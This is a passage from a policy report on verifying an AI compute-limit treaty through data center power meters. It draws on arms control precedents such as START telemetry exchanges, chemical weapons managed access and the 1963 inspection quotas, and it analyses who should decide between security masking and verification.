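| Explain the data format and how to calculate acceleration and the times of warhead releases | Supply wiring plans, the position of each store and generator, and the meter's scale |
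| Demonstrate playback equipment and let the other side acquire it | Run a known training job while inspectors watch the meter |
| Explain or replace a faulty recording within 30 days of a complaint | Explain missing readings within hours |

The deadlines have to be much shorter at a data center. A country usually flies a new missile many times before deploying it, so its rival could wait 50 days for a recording. In 50 days, this report's example 100 MW site could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, more than 100 times the level at which MIRI's draft treaty would ban training.

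START I also required each side to provide an acceleration profile for every flight, calculated from all relevant measurements. If there were no such measurements, the testing side had to supply its engineers' estimate, so a broken sensor did not excuse it from reporting. If a verification meter at a data center failed, a treaty could likewise require the operator to provide other evidence, such as readings from its own meter and a re-run of some of its recorded work.

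The exceptions were narrow and specific:

- Each side could encrypt data on no more than two flights a year of a single existing missile type, and on flights of retired types.
- Even on those flights, it could encrypt only data about the front section, which carries the warheads, or its parts, after they had separated from the rest of the missile.
- It could never encrypt data about how the rocket stages or the device releasing the warheads worked.
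- It could record warhead data on board instead of broadcasting it while hot, electrically charged gas blocked radio signals during reentry. The American Minuteman II could do so throughout its flight, because redesigning it would have been difficult and expensive.

These exceptions protected some warhead secrets but kept the data needed to check throw-weight. Where possible, a warhead that recorded data on board also had to broadcast the measurements it took before and after the radio blackout, and some of those it took during the blackout. These broadcasts helped the other side check that the recording was genuine.

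A data center treaty could similarly exempt measurements that reveal secrets but add little to verification, such as fast current readings from individual chips. Exempting periods from metering would be much riskier than exempting flights. A treaty with MIRI's limit could not allow even seven unmetered hours a year at the example site. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, two exempt days would allow about 7 × 10²⁴ operations, or 7% of the limit. That might be acceptable if the operator could not combine exempt days from many sites.

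American intelligence still wanted to receive Soviet missile broadcasts directly, even though it would get recordings under the treaty. In November 1990, while negotiations continued, White House staff asked what signal parameters the United States would want for the broadcasts if it were to define them. In *Telemetry Signal Parameters* (1990), the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, recommended that the Soviets at least keep to their current practices for transmission power and signal parameters.

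The U.S. State Department's *Releasability of Telemetric Information* sets out a rule that only the country supplying telemetry in the exchange may make it public, unless the two sides agree otherwise. Inspectors could promise to follow the same rule for power readings. This would protect operators from competitors and other countries, but not from the rival government that receives the readings. The two countries accepted the same weakness for missile telemetry because each wanted the other's data.

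A missile test is also a brief event that a government plans and controls, whereas a data center runs all year, usually belongs to a private company, and produces its power signature as a side effect of its work. A battery that hides this signature also protects the grid, while encrypting telemetry does nothing for the missile's flight. Copying START I's rule directly would require operators to expose the signature on the public grid. They should therefore not be held to that rule when a meter behind the battery can supply the signature.

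### New START narrowed the exchange

Russia resisted continuing this arrangement in the New START negotiations with the United States, and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reported at the time that telemetry was delaying the agreement. The treaty, signed in 2010, kept a much smaller exchange of telemetry. It did not limit throw-weight, so the two sides no longer needed telemetry to measure it.

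Under the telemetry annex, published by the U.S. Department of Defense, a country that intends to consider sharing data from a launch must announce the broadcast frequencies in advance and may not encrypt or otherwise block the data to be shared. On any other launch, it may use "any method of denying access" to the broadcast. The countries do not exchange data from the warheads.

Under New START, the United States and Russia could each share telemetry from up to five missile launches a year. They agreed on the number annually and chose one each for 2011. The Daily Signal, which opposed the treaty, expected Russia to share data from tests of aging missiles and withhold data on its new ones. The rules allowed this, but it mattered less than it would have under START I because the data now served mainly to build confidence.

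For power signatures, the same approach would let each operator expose its load at sites or times it chose and mask it everywhere else. Inspectors would learn what ordinary training and inference look like, which could be a useful first step between governments that have not yet agreed on a limit. The approach could not enforce a limit, because a cheater would share readings from a compliant site and train elsewhere. If the inspector chose the site and time instead, and revealed the choice only after the work had finished, every site would need a working meter all the time.

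Russia suspended its participation in New START in early 2023 and stopped exchanging telemetry and other data, and the United States responded in kind, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*. The treaty expired on February 5, 2026, without a replacement, as Liang reported in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty* (2026). The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that the two countries would keep talking and develop a successor.

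An operator could also disconnect a power meter during a political dispute. Inspectors would notice quickly, but they would lose evidence just as the host state became more likely to cheat. After a missile data exchange ends, a country still knows about the missiles its rival has already tested, but a data center's compliance last month reveals little about what it will do next week. The treaty should therefore state how long a meter may go without reporting and what each side may do after that.

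### Hiding equipment but satisfying the inspector

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, deals more directly with private companies. Any member can request a challenge inspection of a site in another member country. The site might be a chemical plant with trade secrets or a military base that has nothing to do with chemical weapons, so the convention allows what it calls managed access.

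Staff may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers and turn off displays. They may limit sample analysis to checking whether particular chemicals are present, which works much like an information barrier. They may also ask inspectors to pick buildings at random instead of entering all of them. A host that gives less than full access must make every reasonable effort to resolve the inspectors' concern by other means.

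This exchange fits power masking well. Suppose an operator installs racks with built-in energy storage that flattens the load before it reaches the inspector's meter. Under the SALT II rule, the two sides would argue about whether the operator did this deliberately. Under managed access, the operator could keep the racks but would have to give the inspector another way to check, such as meters inside a random sample of racks, a tap on the network or a supervised re-run of recorded work. The operator could choose the method that exposed the fewest secrets, as long as the inspector could still use it to answer the same question.

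Someone still has to decide whether the substitute is good enough. When a vessel in a chemical plant is hidden, inspectors have a fairly specific question, such as whether it contains a nerve agent, and a sample might answer it. With a flat power reading, they still can't tell what the chips did over many hours. The treaty could reduce later arguments by listing accepted substitutes and testing each with a known training job.

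Timing is a greater difficulty because the convention lets a host keep inspectors out of the requested area for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country. Chemicals can leave traces that last that long, but computing leaves only records in the building, which the operator may control. In 108 hours the example site could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about 15 times MIRI's limit. Managed access would therefore have to govern meters that are already in place, and inspectors would visit only to check them.

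No member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years, so governments have practiced managed access in exercises but never used it to resolve a real accusation. Inspectors do visit chemical plants routinely, which shows that private companies can accept international inspection under national law. But those visits are occasional, while a power meter would monitor a company's main business continuously.

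### Three inspections a year or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious events on the ground. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and Washington asked for seven. Daley (2026) points out in the War on the Rocks article *Proving the Negative* that inspections offered both assurance and opportunities for espionage.

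In Daley's account, both numbers were political judgments about how much uncertainty each government would accept, not figures worked out by technical experts. The negotiations also stalled over inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty. The treaty the countries signed later that year did not cover underground tests, which most needed inspections.

Expertise could not settle how many inspections to allow. If 100 suspicious events occurred in a year, one of them was a secret test and inspectors chose at random, three inspections would have a 3% chance of catching it and seven would have a 7% chance. Better instruments could raise both chances by ruling out most of the earthquakes. Governments would still have to judge what chance of detection would deter a rival, and how many visits by possible spies they would accept to achieve it.

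A power treaty could set a similar annual quota for opening detailed records or entering protected rooms, so operators would know the most that inspectors could demand. But the quota would have to match the number of alarms. Under a treaty covering 1,000 sites, the daily test described earlier could produce about 365 false alarms a year, and seven inspections would cover only 2% of them. If repeated tests and demonstrations first cleared 95% of these alarms, about 18 would remain, and seven inspections could cover nearly 40% of those.

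Negotiators might also repeat the 1963 compromise and leave out whatever is hardest to verify. A treaty could cover training runs at large data centers and omit small clusters, which would require many inspections that would find little. Such a treaty would be easier to agree on, but a government determined to cheat could move its training to the small clusters.

Seismic waves from underground nuclear tests crossed borders without the host's cooperation. A data center operator can cheaply keep the power fluctuations from AI training off the public grid, so inspectors outside the site might not detect even an ambiguous signal. They would need access to install a meter before anything looked suspicious, and the host would fear espionage through the meter as well as during any later visit.

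Daley thinks the problems of verification also make each other worse in AI. Better analysis helps inspectors detect violations, but it also lets them infer more secrets from the same data. Restricting the data to protect those secrets leaves more uncertainty, which domestic opponents of the treaty can use to demand further access. Power readings handed over today could reveal more in a few years, when a rival has better tools for analyzing them. This strengthens the case for keeping recordings on site and releasing only results.

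Daley's test case is less ambitious than a compute limit, since the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and allow monitoring, but neither would have to stop training. This might be attractive if both governments feared surprise and neither expected a small lead to last. Daley notes that some nuclear agreements rested partly on each side accepting rough equality and its own vulnerability. If a lead in AI could become permanent, the country ahead might refuse any meter that gave its rival warning, however well the meter protected other secrets.

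## Who should decide which goal prevails

In the United States, the company that runs an AI data center mostly decides whether to mask the site's power signature. A utility can require the company to smooth its load, but no treaty yet requires it to keep the signature readable for inspectors. A treaty that limited compute and relied on power meters for verification would have to specify who decides when security and verification conflict.

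### Who sets the rules now

Many data centers follow general information-security standards such as ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* lists these among the most widely used and looks for assumptions in them that fail at AI sites.

The SL5 draft is much stricter, but it also leaves the company in charge. It borrows the rules that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence publishes for rooms holding classified material. In a government facility, an intelligence official approves the finished room, but the draft gives this job to the company's own chief security officer or site security manager. The company also decides which models need protection. The draft's rules for buildings and physical protection make no provision for treaty inspectors, so this officer would have no duty to consider how a new battery or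 shield affects verification.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the US Commerce Department, published its own draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), in July. The draft covers only the computing environment and leaves the building, power and cooling to a separate initiative, so it doesn't cover the power signature. The guidance is voluntary for companies, and NIST's standards don't apply to national security systems unless the officials responsible for those systems agree.

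Guo and Tomlinson recommend "verification-by-design", meaning that operators should build in testing, monitoring and compliance checks from the earliest stages so that users, operators and exporters can trust a site. They don't mention treaties, but the same approach could be extended to include a place for an inspector's meter.

The White House accord that six AI companies signed in September 2026 has four layers, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026): controls on what models can do, an internal team to check those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and a committee of independent directors. The external auditor assesses whether the company's controls on its models work, but does not inspect buildings. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Donald Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in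 *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by December 31, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that agreed the dates, and the Director's office also publishes the rules for secure rooms. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees a more custodial attitude in two directives that the administration issued in June, one of them a national security memorandum. The intelligence community would be an obvious candidate if Washington had to choose who rules on masking tomorrow.

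### Two losses that fall on different people

Masking is worth its cost when it prevents a larger expected loss from spying than it causes through missed violations. Let *p* be the chance that a rival learns something useful from an unmasked power signature in a given year, and *L* the loss if that happens. Let *v* be the chance that the site breaks the compute limit that year, *d* the amount by which masking lowers the chance of catching it, and *V* the loss from a violation that nobody catches. Leaving aside the price of the equipment, which is small, masking pays if

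*pL* > *vdV*

With a trusted meter behind the energy store, *d* is close to zero, so masking the grid connection is usually the right choice. The comparison matters where such a meter would not work, for example because the storage is inside the racks, or where the host state refuses to allow one.

Nobody has good values for these quantities. The values below are invented to show how two competent bodies could use the same formula and reach opposite answers.

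| | Security agency | Arms control body |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival uses the signal, *p* | 20% | 5% |
| Loss if it does, *L* | $2 billion | $1 billion |
| **Expected loss from leakage** | **$400 million** | **$50 million** |
| Chance of a violation, *v* | 0.2% | 2% |
| Fall in the chance of catching it, *d* | 50 points | 50 points |
| Loss from an uncaught violation, *V* | $100 billion | $100 billion |
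| **Expected loss from missed violations** | **$100 million** | **$1 billion** |
| Decision | Mask | Do not mask |

The two bodies agree on two of the five inputs, but their ratios of the two losses differ by a factor of 80. They could disagree this much without either being dishonest. A security agency studies what rivals can intercept, and its officials have to answer for leaks. Its staff may know of a foreign program to tap power lines and be unable to tell anyone. An arms control body studies ways to cheat and has to explain any violation it missed. It probably knows much more about how well the detector works than the security agency does.

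Experience would correct these estimates only slowly, so each body could go on believing its own for years. A spy who reads a current clamp outside the fence may leave no trace, and undetected treaty violations do not appear in any statistics.

The treaty changes the left side of the formula. A site that complies with a ban on large training runs has none to hide, so its power signature reveals mostly customer demand and maintenance. An agency that estimated the harm from leakage before the treaty should therefore estimate it again. Under a high compute limit, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, the site could still be doing permitted runs whose timing is worth protecting.

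As AI becomes more powerful, failures of security and of verification both do more harm, so the size of the stakes doesn't settle which goal should prevail. Thiergart and colleagues describe a company close to fully automating AI research as a primary use case for SL5. A rival who learned that such a company had started a decisive run might try to sabotage it. But a secret run of that kind is also the violation a treaty would most need to detect.

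The formula also adds together losses that different countries bear. When an American site masks its signature, the United States keeps its secrets, while China and the rest of the world bear most of the risk of cheating at the site. An American agency that counted only American losses could ignore the formula's right side, unless it expected China to respond by masking too.

### One battery and five possible deciders

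Suppose the 100 MW site has declared only inference and has a trusted meter on its grid connection under the treaty. A year later, the operator wants to install a battery between the meter and the chips, saying the utility has tightened its limits on power swings. The battery would make the meter's reading nearly flat, whatever the chips were doing.

The explanation is worth questioning, since an inference-only site shouldn't have the large, regular power swings that cause utilities the most trouble. But operators have other legitimate reasons to install a battery. Someone has to decide whether the operator may switch the battery on, and under what conditions.

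**The operator** could decide fastest, because it knows what the utility demands, which equipment is available and when the site can stop for the work. Most such batteries would serve a legitimate purpose, and a treaty that made every electrical upgrade wait for a foreign official's approval would be expensive and unpopular. But the operator is the party under inspection, and a cheating operator would give the same reasons for installing a battery. The operator would also bear little of the loss if the battery hid a violation.

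Operators can have rights without making the final decision. The US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets a site's owner refuse consent to an inspection, and the government then needs a warrant. A court considers whether the search is lawful, and the owner does not judge its own compliance.

**A national security authority** can see evidence that nobody else can. It may know that a rival has been monitoring the power line outside the site, and it can compare that risk with risks elsewhere. In a democracy, it also answers to an elected government, unlike an international inspector. Since the 1990s, the US Defense Department has run a program that helps sites prepare for treaty inspections without exposing unrelated secrets, so security officials can make inspection easier as well as obstruct it.

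Yet this authority belongs to the host state, which may have ordered the violation. Because the state's evidence of a threat is secret, the inspector can't tell a real threat from an excuse. A Chinese agency would also receive the same discretion as its American counterpart, and few people in Washington would accept a Chinese security ministry's word that a battery had to stay unmetered.

**The treaty text** could decide which goal prevails before anyone knew whose battery would be in dispute. Negotiators would then have to accept a rule that bound their own operators as well as the rival's, and engineers would know what to design for. Much depends on the wording. MIRI's draft treaty lists power measurements as a possible verification method but does not say where the meters should go. It also prohibits "deliberate concealment measures" that impede verification by national technical means,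 in almost the same words as SALT II. Applying that ban to this battery would restart the old argument about whether concealment is deliberate.

The test with a known training job would avoid that argument, but even a good test could become outdated. If training methods changed so that the chips no longer worked in step, a meter could pass the test and still miss the runs that mattered. Someone would also have to carry out the test and settle disputes over doubtful results, which the treaty's text can't do by itself.

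A joint commission of the parties could handle questions the treaty leaves open. Its members could discuss intelligence in private, and each would know that a ruling on an American battery would also apply to a Chinese one. Arms control treaties have often used such bodies for this reason. But a commission can deadlock, and which goal prevails then depends on what happens while the parties disagree.

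Under MIRI's draft treaty, the executive council would at first consist of the United States and China. It would act by consensus, and either member could veto decisions of the treaty's technical body. A deadlock would leave the battery running if it was already running when the dispute began, but would keep it off if the rule were that it stayed disconnected until both sides agreed. The default therefore matters at least as much as the voting rule. Delay also matters, because the example site could pass the draft's limit on training in about seven hours.

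**An independent inspectorate** is best placed to judge the technical question and has no stake in whether this operator gets its battery. Its staff could test the meter in a day. Standing access for inspectors has domestic precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear power plant. MIRI's draft would give its technical body the much stronger power to make an operator switch off hardware if the body judged that verification could not provide enough assurance, though either council member could veto the decision.

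An inspectorate would answer for missed violations but not for leaked secrets, so it would tend to ask for more meters, faster readings and wider access than it needed. Some of its staff might work for a rival's intelligence service. Its mistakes could also be expensive. If a chip-hour is worth $2, shutting down 100,000 chips unnecessarily would cost $4.8 million a day.

The five should share the decision, because it consists of several smaller ones. The operator is best placed to choose the battery. The treaty text should set the test and the default. The inspectorate should run the test, since both sides can watch and repeat it. The national security authority should be able to choose among approved ways of satisfying the inspector, but not to refuse them all. The commission should hear appeals and update the test as technology changes.

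For this battery, the operator could send the inspectorate a wiring diagram a few weeks before installation. MIRI's draft already requires 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips. Inspectors would put a second meter on the battery's cable and run the known training job with the battery off and then on. If the combined readings showed the rhythm both times, the operator could use the battery from that day. Otherwise, it would stay disconnected behind a sealed switch while the commission considered the case.

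That default is much less disruptive than switching off the chips, and it keeps the old meter useful. However, a site that couldn't meet the utility's limits without the battery would have to reduce its load during the dispute. The operator would therefore have a good reason to give early notice and choose a battery that was easy to meter.

### What a national veto does to reciprocity

The United States has reserved the right to refuse treaty inspections before. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 lets the president deny a request to inspect any facility in the country after determining that the inspection may threaten national security interests. The convention gives no member such a right. Its executive council can stop a challenge inspection it considers frivolous or abusive, but only within 12 hours and by a three-quarters majority.

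A second exception is in the US Additional Protocol with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which came into force in 2009 and gave the agency wider access to American nuclear sites and information. The protocol excludes cases where the United States decides that access would reach activities of "direct national security significance", or places and information connected with them.

The best argument for copying these exceptions is that the US Senate might never approve a treaty without a security exception, and a flawed treaty in force could be worth more than a perfect one that the Senate rejected. A government may also have military computing that it would not show to a rival on any terms.

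The two precedents are weak evidence, though, that a veto does little harm. The nuclear treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so the IAEA is not trying to establish that it has none, and excluding weapons work leaves no gap in what the agency is there to check. Nobody requested a challenge inspection under the chemical weapons convention in its first 25 years, so no president needed to deny one. A compute treaty would limit the United States and China in the same way, and each would join largely to get evidence about the other.

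A simple calculation shows what happens if each country decides alone. Say that masking its own sites from inspectors is worth 10 to each country in secrets kept, and that losing sight of the other's sites costs it 30. These are the results, compared with both countries staying readable:

| | China stays readable | China masks |
|---|---|---|
| **United States stays readable** | Both 0 | US −30, China +10 |
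| **United States masks** | US +10, China −30 | Both −20 |

The United States is better off by 10 if it masks, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both therefore mask, and each ends up 20 worse off than if neither had. An unrestricted veto gives each side the legal right to make this choice. If keeping secrets were worth 30 and being unable to monitor the rival set each back only 10, both would gain from masking and should not base a treaty on power meters.

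Each government could retaliate against the other's vetoes, which would restrain both somewhat. But retaliation works poorly when a veto might be justified. If Washington exempted three sites for honest reasons, Beijing could exempt three in return, and neither would know whether the other had started to cheat.

Even a few exemptions could seriously weaken verification, because a cheating state would do its forbidden training run at the exempt sites. If a country exempted five of its hundred 100 MW sites, inspectors could still monitor 95% of its computing capacity. But the five exempt sites could together perform about 2 × 10²⁰ operations a second, enough to reach 10²⁶ operations in six days.

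Negotiators could therefore limit exemptions by computing capacity instead of by the number of sites. At the speed assumed throughout this report, an H100 performs about 1.3 × 10²² operations a year. Keeping a country's exempt chips below a combined 10²⁶ FLOP a year would require a cap of about 8,000 H100s, which draw roughly 8 MW. That might be enough for some sensitive military work. Under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the cap would be about 80 H100s, which is too few to satisfy most defense ministries and leaves almost no room for a national veto. Inspectors would still have to confirm how many chips were at the exempt sites, perhaps by counting them on delivery.

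MIRI's draft treaty tries to avoid complete exemptions. More sensitive sites could have more automated monitoring and fewer visits by foreigners, though MIRI acknowledges in its commentary that this unequal treatment might seem unfair. But a challenge inspection needs the consensus of the executive council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection of its own territory without citing national security. Both governments might insist on this veto, but it makes the permanent meters more important, because the treaty could not rely on a visit when something looked wrong.

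### Decisions made before the building opens

Data center designers may settle much of this question before any government does. Thiergart and colleagues want companies to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of choosing to, so the buildings and hardware have to be ready in advance. Their draft calls for building shielding and power conditioning into the facility as far as practicable. Every opening for power, cooling or fire suppression has to preserve the protected area's sealed perimeter.

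A treaty could be put in place much faster than a new data center could be built. MIRI's draft treaty would give governments 120 days after it took effect to move all but the smallest groups of AI chips into declared sites for continuous monitoring. Inspectors would therefore have to work with the sites' existing wiring.

How hard it is to add a power meter later depends on where the energy storage is. If the battery is in the yard and its cables are accessible, workers can add a meter during a short outage. If the storage is inside thousands of racks, in a shielded room that the company's security officer has already approved, adding a meter may require new openings, new racks and a new approval. The operator could then truthfully say that monitoring would compromise security or cost too much, and secrecy would prevail without anyone having decided that it should.

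Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar problem. Originally, the IAEA normally received a new plant's design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when construction was well advanced. In the early 1990s, the agency began asking for preliminary designs as soon as a government decided to build. It also publishes guidance on designing plants that are easier to inspect, which lowers owners' costs.

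The equivalent for a data center is modest. Builders could leave an accessible length of cable and an empty cabinet between each energy store and the chips, with a conduit from there to the edge of the site. Where storage has to go inside the racks, they could leave room behind it for a sealed meter box. If adding these meter points later meant shutting down the 100 MW site for three days, the shutdown would cost $14.4 million at $2 per chip-hour. Preparations costing $200,000 would then pay for themselves if the chance of a treaty that needed them was above about 1.4%.

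An empty cabinet on the main power cable is also a convenient place for a spy's sensor, so an operator might reasonably object to it. But the cable has to be somewhere, and the operator can lock the cabinet and watch it like the rest of the electrical yard. Building the cabinet does not commit anyone to letting an inspector use it.

The NIST initiative on power and cooling would be a natural place to recommend reserving space for a meter, since it will cover the equipment that determines where a meter can go. NIST could make this recommendation without taking any position on whether the United States should accept a compute limit.
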